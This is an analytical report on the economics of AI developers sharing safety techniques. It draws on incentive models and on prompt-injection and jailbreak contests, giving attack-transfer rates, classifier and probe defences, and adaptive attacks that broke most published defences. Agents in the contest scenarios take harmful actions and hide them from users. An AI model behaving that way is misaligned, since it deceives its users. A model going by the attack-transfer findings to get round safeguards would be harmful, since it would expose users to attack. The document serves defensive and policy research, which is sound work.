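All amounts are in millions of dollars a year. If k = 100, g = 40 and r = 1, the left side is 0.06 × 60 + 1 = 4.6, so sharing pays as long as c is below 4.6. If g = 120 instead, the left side is 0.06 × (−20) + 1 = −0.2. Sharing then doesn't pay even if it costs nothing, because the rival's failures are worth more to the developer than what it gets in return. The real values of k and g would have to be estimated from market data.

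More competitors can make sharing more attractive. If customers leaving the rival split equally among four companies, each company would gain 30 instead of 120. The left side would rise to 5.2 if k stayed the same.

Displacement can reverse the decision. Suppose attackers who can no longer break the rival's model turn to the developer's, raising the developer's chance of an incident by one percentage point. If an incident of its own would cost the developer 300, this adds 3 to the cost of sharing. When g is 40, that would leave only 1.6 to cover the lost lead and any leaks.

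The same quantities appear, without numbers, in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarises a paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. In the paper, cooperation means that companies take proper precautions while continuing to compete. A company might want to take these precautions but fear that a less careful competitor will reach the market first. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, if they all benefit from safe development, and if a failure anywhere would hurt them all. It also helps if they have little to gain by skipping precautions that others take, and little to lose if a competitor skips them.

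In the worked decision, k is high when a failure hurts everyone. Trust raises a developer's expected return from sharing. The paper recommends building cooperation through joint research, openness to outside scrutiny, better information about the risks, and rewards for high standards. But it is mainly about whether companies take precautions at all, and a company could meet every standard while keeping its best technique secret.

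### Does competition make AI safer?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The supplier first pays for some safety training and then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before deciding how much to sell. When a chatbot misbehaves, the firm that uses it bears the cost.

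The competing firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. Preventing accidents lowers a firm's costs, which helps it take sales from its competitors. The industry gains less than the firm does, because part of the firm's gain comes at its competitors' expense. Suppose that doubling the training data halves the accidents, and that the products are halfway between unrelated and identical. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two firms aim for about 15% more safety data than is best for the industry, and five firms for about 53% more. But adding firms can reduce the total amount of safety training, because each firm sells less and so has less to gain from preventing accidents.

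The supplier may do too little safety training, because the training protects every firm that uses the model but the supplier captures only part of that value through its fees. If doubling the protection takes four times as much data, and the supplier charges by subscription and captures half the value, it may provide only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but they do not get it by negotiating separately.

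No firm in this model shares techniques with a rival. A firm that did would lose money, because its profits fall when a competitor's costs fall. In the terms of the worked decision, g is positive and k is zero. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, where k would be largest.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that competition makes AI less safe. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. As more firms join, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

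When more than a certain number of firms compete to build AGI, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, the others should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

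The two models reach opposite conclusions because they deal with different kinds of failure. In Tsoy's model, each firm bears the losses from its own accidents, and being safer helps it sell more. In the AGI race model, a catastrophe hurts everyone and the first firm to finish gets the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not study the exchange of safety techniques, but they do study the effect of giving every firm more resources. They find that this always brings AGI sooner, and that it makes AGI safer when there are few firms but more dangerous when there are many. A finished technique resembles extra resources because it frees the recipient's staff for other work. But it also reduces the resources needed for safety, so sharing it need not make AGI more dangerous when there are many firms.

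Companies may also compete by choosing when to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can push firms to release too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments without paying for their own. Sharing the results would make waiting even more attractive, unless the firms also agreed how to split the cost of the experiments.

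### Will cheaper safety be spent on performance?

A shared technique might leave the rival's product just as dangerous. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, in which companies trade off safety against performance. It begins with a breakthrough that makes AI systems safer at little cost, and every relevant company learns of it. Their systems would be safer if the companies kept performance the same, but competition pushes them to use the breakthrough to build more capable systems at the old level of risk.

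An improved defence against prompt injection could have this effect, since a developer might respond by letting its agent make payments as well as read email. Suppose that in the worked decision the rival used half of its added safety in this way, so that its yearly chance of an incident fell only to 7%. With k = 100, g = 40 and r = 1, the left side would drop from 4.6 to 2.8. If the rival used all of its added safety, only the return of 1 would remain. The developer that shared the defence would also lose more from giving up its lead, because its rival would now have a better product.

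Trager and his co-authors find that companies are less able to trade added safety for performance when they are already close to the highest practical performance. Extra safety then simply lowers the risk. A safety breakthrough may therefore do the most good among companies that care little about safety, since they are already pushing performance as far as they can. Among moderately careful companies, only a large breakthrough is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough could even raise total risk, but only under assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

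*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more optimistic about safety research. It models two firms whose AI capabilities can get ahead of safety research. If a firm races at full speed, the gap between capabilities and safety grows by 0.4 units a year when safety advances 60% as fast, and by 0.2 when it advances 80% as fast. Faster safety progress makes firms more willing to keep pace with safety. A leader may even pause while its competitor catches up, but if safety is too far behind, the leader races forever.

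*Cooperating against Catastrophe* differs from Trager's model partly because a firm that slows down can lead its competitor to slow down too. Faster progress on safety shortens the wait, so sharing techniques could encourage restraint by speeding up that progress. Cooperation is still not guaranteed, since two firms that start level at the limit of what is safe may settle into either racing or advancing only as fast as safety progress allows.

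### Sharing with a laggard

A leader might share its discoveries to persuade a competitor to stay out of a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states competing to be first to develop a transformative technology. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty in which they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

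Sharing knowledge can sustain a deal in which the laggard stops racing, even when money can't. A laggard that receives one large payment can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to compete, and the laggard will expect this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. When the rewards for winning are high, the deal sometimes works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. It can work even if neither side can fully monitor the other.

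Copying this arrangement would raise antitrust problems for companies, because it involves a promise to stay out of a market. The model is also of little use for understanding robustness, because it has no separate spending on safety and the discoveries are shared in exchange for restraint.

Laboratories could also arrange exchanges through a broker. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes one that would help AI laboratories pool computing power, data and intellectual property. Because pooling speeds up progress, the broker would charge a fee to cover the added risk of catastrophe. Laboratories would use the broker if direct deals were expensive to negotiate and verify, and if pooling was worth much more than the fee. They would have reason to deal honestly, since cheating could exclude them from later deals. The broker should charge much less, or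 nothing, for a technique that only improved robustness, because it would reduce risk.

Sharing can also reveal how advanced a developer is. A detailed report on a model's weaknesses, for example, may show a competitor what the model can do. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, finds that competitors who learn they are far apart may compete less, while those who learn they are close may neglect safety in order to win. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each competitor know only its own if even a tiny lead guarantees victory, but it is often safer if luck also plays a substantial part. The paper does not model the sharing of safety techniques, but it suggests that developers should be able to exchange them without revealing how close their next models are to release.

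### Why the models disagree

For each of the main models, the table shows what passes between rivals and how one company's greater safety or know-how affects the other.

| Model | What rivals share | Effect on the other company |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Security information and methods | No direct effect, but the rival spends less on work it might share |
| Gal-Or and Ghose | Security information and methods | Both can charge more, unless sharing lowers the rival's cost per sale |
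| von Hippel | Practical know-how | It loses an exclusive advantage |
| Tsoy | Nothing | It loses sales |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing | It faces less risk of a catastrophe |
| Trager and co-authors | A breakthrough everyone already has | It may face a more capable rival |

Only the first two papers treat sharing security techniques as a decision, and neither is about AI. They disagree about whether companies will share, because Gordon and colleagues leave out prices, while Gal-Or and Ghose make higher prices the main reward. That reward is doubtful for AI developers whose customers can't see what they share. When each company has something the other wants, the prospect of repeated exchange, as among the steelmakers, seems a more plausible motive.

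In the AI models, the motive to share also seems to depend on the type of failure. If a chatbot helped someone make a weapon, governments might restrict every developer, and customers would have little reason to think a competitor's model was safer. k would be high and g low, so even a selfish developer could gain by sharing its safeguards. If a prompt injection made an agent send a customer's files to a stranger, it would mainly harm the agent's developer and that developer's customers, some of whom would switch to a competitor. A company with a much better defence against prompt injection therefore has more reason to keep it to itself, unless its rivals can offer something of similar value.

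## Experiments: whether attacks and defences carry over between AI models

The worked decision assumed that a developer's technique would cut a rival's yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. That can happen only if the two companies' models share flaws and a defence built for one also works on the other. In 2023, Andy Zou and co-authors reported that attacks developed on open-weight models also worked on commercial chatbots.

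### How often an attack works on another model

In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran a large prompt-injection contest with the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one of the 41 scenarios, an agent sorts a user's email, and an attacker who controls one message tries to make the agent mark an urgent message as read. In most scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

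The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. About 53% of them worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. How often attacks worked on other models depended heavily on which model they had first succeeded against.

| Model the attacks first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
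|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (original target) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the best-defended model often beat the others too, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Many attacks fail even when repeated on the same model, which makes the top row more striking. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time, so an attack that beat Opus may have been about as reliable on some rivals' models as on Opus. But only 44 attacks beat Opus and went into the rerun, so a rate of 44% could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Contestants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which probably inflated all of these figures.

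This pattern makes a fair trade in flaw reports difficult. Suppose Alder has the better-defended model, and each company gives the other 100 attacks that beat its own model. If 60% of Alder's attacks work on Birch's model and 2% of Birch's work on Alder's, Birch learns of 60 flaws and Alder learns of two. The steelmakers in von Hippel's study insisted on reciprocity, which Alder could not get by swapping attacks alone. Alder would need to want something else from Birch, or have its own reasons to want Birch's model to fail less often.

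Gray Swan's arrangement for sharing attacks can leave out developers whose models are vulnerable to them. It gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full collection to the UK institute and its American counterpart. OpenAI therefore did not receive the attacks that worked on Opus, although at least 44% of them also worked on each of OpenAI's models. Developers can, however, ask to have a model tested against the full benchmark, which would show them how vulnerable it is without giving them the attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection AI, the contest has continued, with the latest of six rounds in August 2026.

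Models can also have the same kind of weakness without falling to the same attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier contest, reports attack success near 100% across a diverse set of models. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three secrets each and tested them with an automated attacker that changed its approach after each failure. All three models revealed every secret, GPT-5.4 and Gemini within ten rounds and Claude later. Because the attacker adapted to each model separately, this result gives little evidence about whether a report of one model's flaw would have helped to fix another's. It does suggest that all three developers need better defences of the same type.

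### Why models have flaws in common

One explanation for why jailbreaks carry over between models is that different models represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They combined 33 known jailbreaks with 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each combination from every model. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by its average score, and counted the jailbreak as successful if its best answer scored at least 0.5.

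To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and used each model's activations to find the 100 prompts closest to each one. The similarity of two models is

m = (neighbours that both models pick) / (neighbours that at least one model picks).

If two models share 44 of their 100 neighbours on average, their similarity score is m = 44/156 = 0.28. In highly similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of whether it would succeed on the other. Some less similar pairs showed the same pattern, so similarity alone cannot explain it.

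The researchers then made models more alike by distillation, training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. In the pair that changed most, m rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the original, even though the imitator had never seen the original respond to a harmful request. This is better evidence than the correlation that similarity causes transfer, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But the largest model had 70 billion parameters, and none was a closed frontier model. Angell and colleagues also note that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training.

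If the same holds for frontier models, a company that distils a rival's model also copies some of that model's weaknesses, and attackers can use the copy to practise attacking the original. The two companies would gain a lot from exchanging flaw reports, though a developer is unlikely to want to help a company that has copied its model.

Dziemian and colleagues suspect a different common cause, the training that teaches models to follow instructions. They cite 63 nearly identical attacks from one contestant, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Similar training data could also contribute. Angell and colleagues found that distillation barely changed the similarity of models from the same family, possibly because those models had already learned from the same data. Neither study varied the data while holding everything else constant, so it is unknown how much data, instruction training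 and internal representations each contribute.

Across all the models in the contest, the correlation between general ability and vulnerability to attack was weak and not statistically significant. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. Robustness seemed to depend more on how each developer trained its models. This is encouraging for sharing, because a company can adopt a rival's training method more easily than it can match the rival's computing power.

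### What a success rate leaves out

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injected message, because contestants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess or find out this information, so the rates don't measure how often people are harmed.

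The amount of harm also depends on how often attacks occur, which laboratory experiments cannot measure. Suppose one in 10,000 documents that an agent reads contains an injection. At a success rate of 0.5%, one document in 2 million would cause harm, and at 8.5%, one in about 118,000. If attacks were a hundred times as common, the better-defended agent would suffer more harm than the weaker one does at the lower attack rate. Nor can laboratory experiments show whether a blocked attacker gives up or tries another model.

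Success rates also varied widely between tasks. Contestants never beat Opus in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of success. Because the 0.5% is an average, an attacker would need far fewer attempts in some scenarios and might never succeed in others.

Some jailbreaks succeed but make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one jailbreak, but only to 49% under another. Automated graders also make errors. Angell and colleagues noticed that weaker graders often counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing harmful.

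Other misuse never shows up as a successful attack. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), researchers trained open-weight models on harmless answers from well-guarded frontier models and recovered up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability.

### Anthropic's classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these safeguards, which are trained from written rules, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The first generation increased computation by almost a quarter, but the second increases it by about 1%.

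Cunningham and colleagues built the newer system in steps and had people attack each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a serious flaw if it drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Version | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
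|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first screen | 28 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Uses a probe as the first screen | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is certain, but the gain in robustness from the last step is less so. The final version faced about 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate of failure, testers would have found between three and four flaws on average, and would have found one or none more than a tenth of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer versions combined, which had eight flaws in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with the cheap first screen, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

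The original design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two versions protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier. This suggests that a text-only classifier can be moved from one model to another, at least within a company.

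### What another developer can reuse

Defences that run outside the model are the easiest to transfer between models. The study that extracted secrets from three frontier models also tested nine defensive set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model protecting itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Any company could use such a filter with any model, but code that looks for a known secret is much easier to write than code that recognises advice on building a weapon.

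A developer can use another company's language model as the monitor for that harder job. Reflection AI tried this with its own model, Beam, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, detected 72.7% of harmful passages in Beam's conversations without special training for the task. A probe that Reflection built for Beam detected 93.1%. Both used thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a preliminary test. But Kimi K3 did slightly better than the probe on single, standalone requests when both had to keep false alarms low. Another company's model is therefore a reasonable starting point, though a purpose-built monitor can do much better on the task it was built for.

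A probe works only on the model it was trained for. Beam's probe reads 5,120 activations for each piece of text. The 300th activation in Beam has no connection with the 300th in Gemini, so the weights learned on Beam would be meaningless on Gemini. Anthropic has the same problem between its own models, so the probe that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to read that model's activations.

Google DeepMind easily reused the idea behind Anthropic's probe, but a probe of the same type raised many false alarms on Google's data. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried a probe of this type on cyber misuse. It wrongly flagged 13.6% of very long but ordinary coding requests and 75% of harmless conversations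 about security. The design Google chose instead cut these figures to 1.2% and 11.5%, but it missed more attacks, including 26% of those spread over several messages, compared with 5% for the older type. Google accepted this because false alarms on ordinary traffic would affect far more people. Anthropic had been trying to detect requests for help with weapons, not hacking, so the poor result on Google's data doesn't mean that the probe worked badly for its original purpose.

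Training methods can cross between companies too, with some adjustment. Cunningham and colleagues had to train a probe on conversations that carried a single label, harmful or harmless, even though a harmful conversation may begin innocently. Their solution was to give each position t in the text the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's score at that position, the sum runs over all positions, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If three positions score 0, 0 and 3 and τ = 1, the last gets 91% of the weight. The probe can then treat the innocent opening as innocent without much penalty. Reflection adapted this rule but set τ at 0.1, which concentrates almost all the weight on the highest score. It also labelled separate passages instead of whole exchanges and gave its probe a memory of earlier messages. OpenAI has designed probes of its own, and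 they combine information across a conversation in much the same way as Google's.

Training data may be the most useful thing to share, because text is not tied to one model. Reflection ran recorded conversations, including some that other models had produced, through Beam to obtain activations. Anthropic reused its classifier's training examples for its probe and needed only about a quarter of them. Reflection's probe was still improving when the training set reached a million labelled passages. Receiving a set that large would save a rival a great deal of work, which also gives the owner a reason not to share it.

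Every developer still needs some data from its own users. At the same threshold, Reflection's probe caught 98% of harmful sessions in artificial conversations but 92.5% in data from real deployment, where it also raised false alarms almost three times as often. Companies also draw the line between permitted and harmful requests in different places, so the recipient might have to relabel the borderline cases.

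None of these studies measured how well one company's finished defence protects another company's model, so they can't show whether the fall from 10% to 4% in the worked decision is realistic.

### Does publishing a defence help attackers?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Designs tend to leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. Computer security has adopted this principle. An AI defence has no exact equivalent of a key, but a developer can publish the design of a classifier while keeping its learned weights, thresholds and training examples private. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this. Their paper gives the formula that combines the two final scores (55% probe, 45% classifier), but an attacker can't rebuild the system from it.

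The principle also affects how to test a defence, since a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* traces the demand for testing against adaptive attacks to earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model misclassify them.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations applied this standard to 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most of the defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Against two defences that add instructions to the model's input, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a fixed list of attacks to over 95%. Against one model trained to resist prompt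 injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against the best of four separate detectors and over 90% of the time against the rest. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks where automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, the contestants between them succeeded every time.

The study deliberately favoured the attackers. They had large computing budgets, and some could see a detector's confidence scores, which a real service would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much time or money that would take. A defence that failed could still deter an attacker with little of either. Constitutional classifiers were not among the 12 defences tested, so the study neither confirms nor undermines Anthropic's figures.

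Reflection's results are also incomplete by this standard, because the attackers had never faced the company's probe and so had no chance to work around it. When Reflection replayed successful attacks on Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, although 16 of the 88 harmful tasks still had at least one attack the probe missed.

High success rates against published defences don't prove that publication caused the failures. Testing that requires comparing attacks on the same defence by people who know how it works and people who don't. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison for a defence that relies partly on a hidden check. Attackers who knew nothing about it succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore helped, but the defence still failed most of the time. More than 90% of attacks also succeeded against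 Google's Model Armor, a commercial detector whose design is not public.

So the objection to publishing is partly right, but these results give little support to relying mainly on secrecy. The comparison covers only one defence on one model, and a small loss of effectiveness could matter more for a strong system. If a classifier stops 99.9% of attacks while its design is secret and 99.8% once it is public, twice as many attacks get through after publication. A developer with a defence that good has a better case for withholding details than one whose defence fails either way.

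But publication also lets other people find mistakes. A rival that believed the original figures for the 12 defences might have adopted one and left its users exposed to attacks. Nasr and colleagues could correct those figures only because they had access to the defences, and they urge developers to make defences easy for outsiders to test with attacks. Anthropic's experience also suggests that developers can repair a published defence after new attacks get past it. After describing its first classifiers, the company found two kinds of attack that defeated them, and it published both along with an improved design.

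Developers can get some of this scrutiny without publishing how a defence works. Anthropic gave the American and British government institutes access to its systems at various stages of development so that they could keep testing them, according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This lets skilled testers attack a defence while its details stay hidden from criminals and competitors. Competitors gain nothing from the tests, though, unless the institutes are free to pass on what they learn.

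## Field data: how attackers and defenders respond to better security

When one developer improves its defences, a blocked attacker may give up or turn to a rival's model, and experiments can't show which is more common. The best measurements of this choice come from car theft. Two studies of the same anti-theft device, one in the United States and one in Mexico, found opposite effects on people without it.

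### Hidden and visible protection

Lojack is a small radio transmitter that an installer hides in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the company switches the transmitter on remotely, and trackers follow the signal. Cars with Lojack have no sticker to show it, so a thief can't tell which cars have it.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) reports that car thefts fell by 10% to 50% in American cities when Lojack arrived, although only about 2% of cars had the device. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports falls of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. These raw figures also reflect whatever else changed in those cities over the same years, so the whole drop can't be credited to Lojack.

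A few Lojack transmitters can have a large effect because thieves often sell to chop shops, which strip stolen cars for parts. If 2% of cars have Lojack, a chop shop that takes in 100 stolen cars a year has an 87% chance of receiving at least one that leads the police to it. This makes every stolen car riskier to handle. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the people who paid for Lojack received less than a tenth of its total benefit. They found no sign that thieves turned to other crimes.

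In Mexico, Ford fitted the same device to every new car of certain models in four states and advertised which models had it, so thieves could tell which cars were protected. Ford was Lojack's only customer there for several years. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) compared thefts before and after each model joined the programme, using insurers' records from 1999 to 2005. Thefts of the protected models fell by about 55%, but most of the prevented thefts were replaced by thefts in neighbouring states without the programme, particularly of the same Ford models. Thefts did not change significantly in more distant states or among other cars in the four Lojack states.

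The displacement finding depends on the statistical model. A simple comparison of theft rates before and after Lojack shows the fall for protected cars but no rise anywhere else. The rise appears only when Gonzalez-Navarro compares thefts with the number expected from each state's earlier trend. The records also cover only insured cars and list the state where each was sold, which may not be where its owner kept it. The pattern still makes sense, because a thief with a buyer for parts from a particular Ford model needs a car of that model, and an unprotected one across the state border is a better substitute than a different model nearby.

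Ayres and Levitt give barbed wire and deadbolts as examples of visible precautions that may push crime onto unprotected neighbours. A defence helps other people when attackers can't tell who has it, or when it makes that kind of attack less profitable overall. It can harm them when attackers can see who has it and can easily switch to a similar target.

People trying to jailbreak a chatbot nearly always know whose chatbot it is, so they are in the same position as the Mexican thieves. If one model refuses their first few requests, they can switch to another. The models most at risk from this displacement are probably those with similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

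An attacker who plants a prompt injection on a web page usually doesn't know which company's agent will read it. Suppose agents from four developers visit the page equally often and each obeys the instructions 5% of the time. If one developer makes its agents immune, the page works on 3.75% of visits instead of 5%, and the attacker can't make up the difference by choosing another target. If the page was barely worth setting up before, the attacker gives up, and the other three companies' users are safer too. The effect is likely to be small at first, because planting instructions costs so little that even a low success rate can be profitable. It also disappears if the attacker knows which agent a particular victim uses.

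### Misusers who work with several models

Some of the reports that developers publish on the misuse they catch describe people who use more than one company's models. In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI also banned Chinese-speaking users who were working on phishing and had asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek's model. The following month, Google described malware that Russian state hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware prompted Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to write commands, then ran them on the victim's computer.

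One case from OpenAI's February 2026 report comes closer to showing displacement. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. Some weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

These cases show that switching is easy, but not how often better defences cause it, since people also use several models for their different strengths. Measuring displacement would require data on misuse at several companies before and after one of them improved its safeguards. Each developer sees only its own users, and nobody sees what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. The companies also choose which cases to publish.

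Sharing information that helps identify particular attackers could work more like Lojack, the hidden car tracker. If an attacker caught by one developer lost their accounts at all of them, attackers would have less reason to switch developers, and testing even the weakest model's safeguards would be riskier. This would not deter people who already run an open-weight model themselves.

### Phishing lists that competitors kept to themselves

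Banks hire take-down companies to remove phishing sites, which imitate a bank's website to steal passwords. Each company compiles its own list of sites from its own detectors and from lists it obtains elsewhere. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, collected six months of lists from several sources, including two take-down companies, and monitored every site until it disappeared. The two companies gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other, so a company often didn't know about a site attacking its own client even though the other company did.

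Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, shows how long sites lasted depending on whether the business they imitated knew about them.

| Where the site was | Average lifetime if known | Average lifetime if unknown | Median lifetime if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free web hosting | 4.3 hours | 114.7 hours | 29 hours |
| Hacked computers | 3.5 hours | 103.8 hours | 10 hours |

The medians are much lower than the averages, so a minority of sites that stayed up for weeks accounts for much of the difference. Some of those sites may have been harder to remove for other reasons. Across the two companies' clients, sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and two days longer when it learned of them late.

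*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post by the researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, estimates that the failure to share put $326 million a year at risk. The figure comes from a model they call "rough and ready", and it measures the money exposed to theft, which is more than criminals would have taken.

Almost all the benefit of sharing would have gone to company A's clients. Clayton estimates that, over six months, pooling the lists would have cut their exposure from $276 million to $113 million (59%), and that of company B's clients from $32 million to $28.5 million (11%). Like the developer with the better-defended model in the earlier exchange of attacks, B had little to gain from a straight swap. Clayton cautions that B may not have been better at finding sites. A had larger banks as clients, and companies missed a higher proportion of the sites that attacked large banks.

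Anti-virus companies, by contrast, have exchanged samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. One likely reason for the difference is that take-down companies also sell their lists. A list loses a lot of its value when a rival has it too, so ΔR is high compared with R in von Hippel's calculation. Anti-virus companies can still compete on how quickly and accurately their products use a shared sample.

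Moore and Clayton argued that the banks, which pay for the service and would all benefit, should force the companies to share. Moore also tried to persuade the companies directly and failed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*. Eric Olson, a vice president at Cyveillance, objected to forced sharing in a comment on the researchers' post. He wrote that detecting sites quickly takes expensive technology and staff, and that companies forced to give the results to weaker competitors would put their money into other products, leaving the banks with the least competent suppliers. Neither Olson nor Moore and Clayton had data on what forced sharing would do to investment. Blomquist and colleagues had the same worry as Olson about AI safety research.

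### Making members contribute

Clayton suggested that the take-down companies could form a club whose members would exchange lists. New companies could not join just to take what the others had collected. In 2014, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec set up a similar group for computer security, the Cyber Threat Alliance. Its members, many of them direct competitors, must each contribute a minimum amount of threat information to receive what the others contribute.

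This minimum-contribution rule deals with the problem in Gordon and colleagues' model, where nobody shares because each company saves money by withholding. A member that stops contributing loses access to everyone else's data. But a minimum is easier to set for quantity than for value, so a company could meet it with routine material and keep its best discoveries for its own customers. Developers exchanging jailbreaks would have the same problem.

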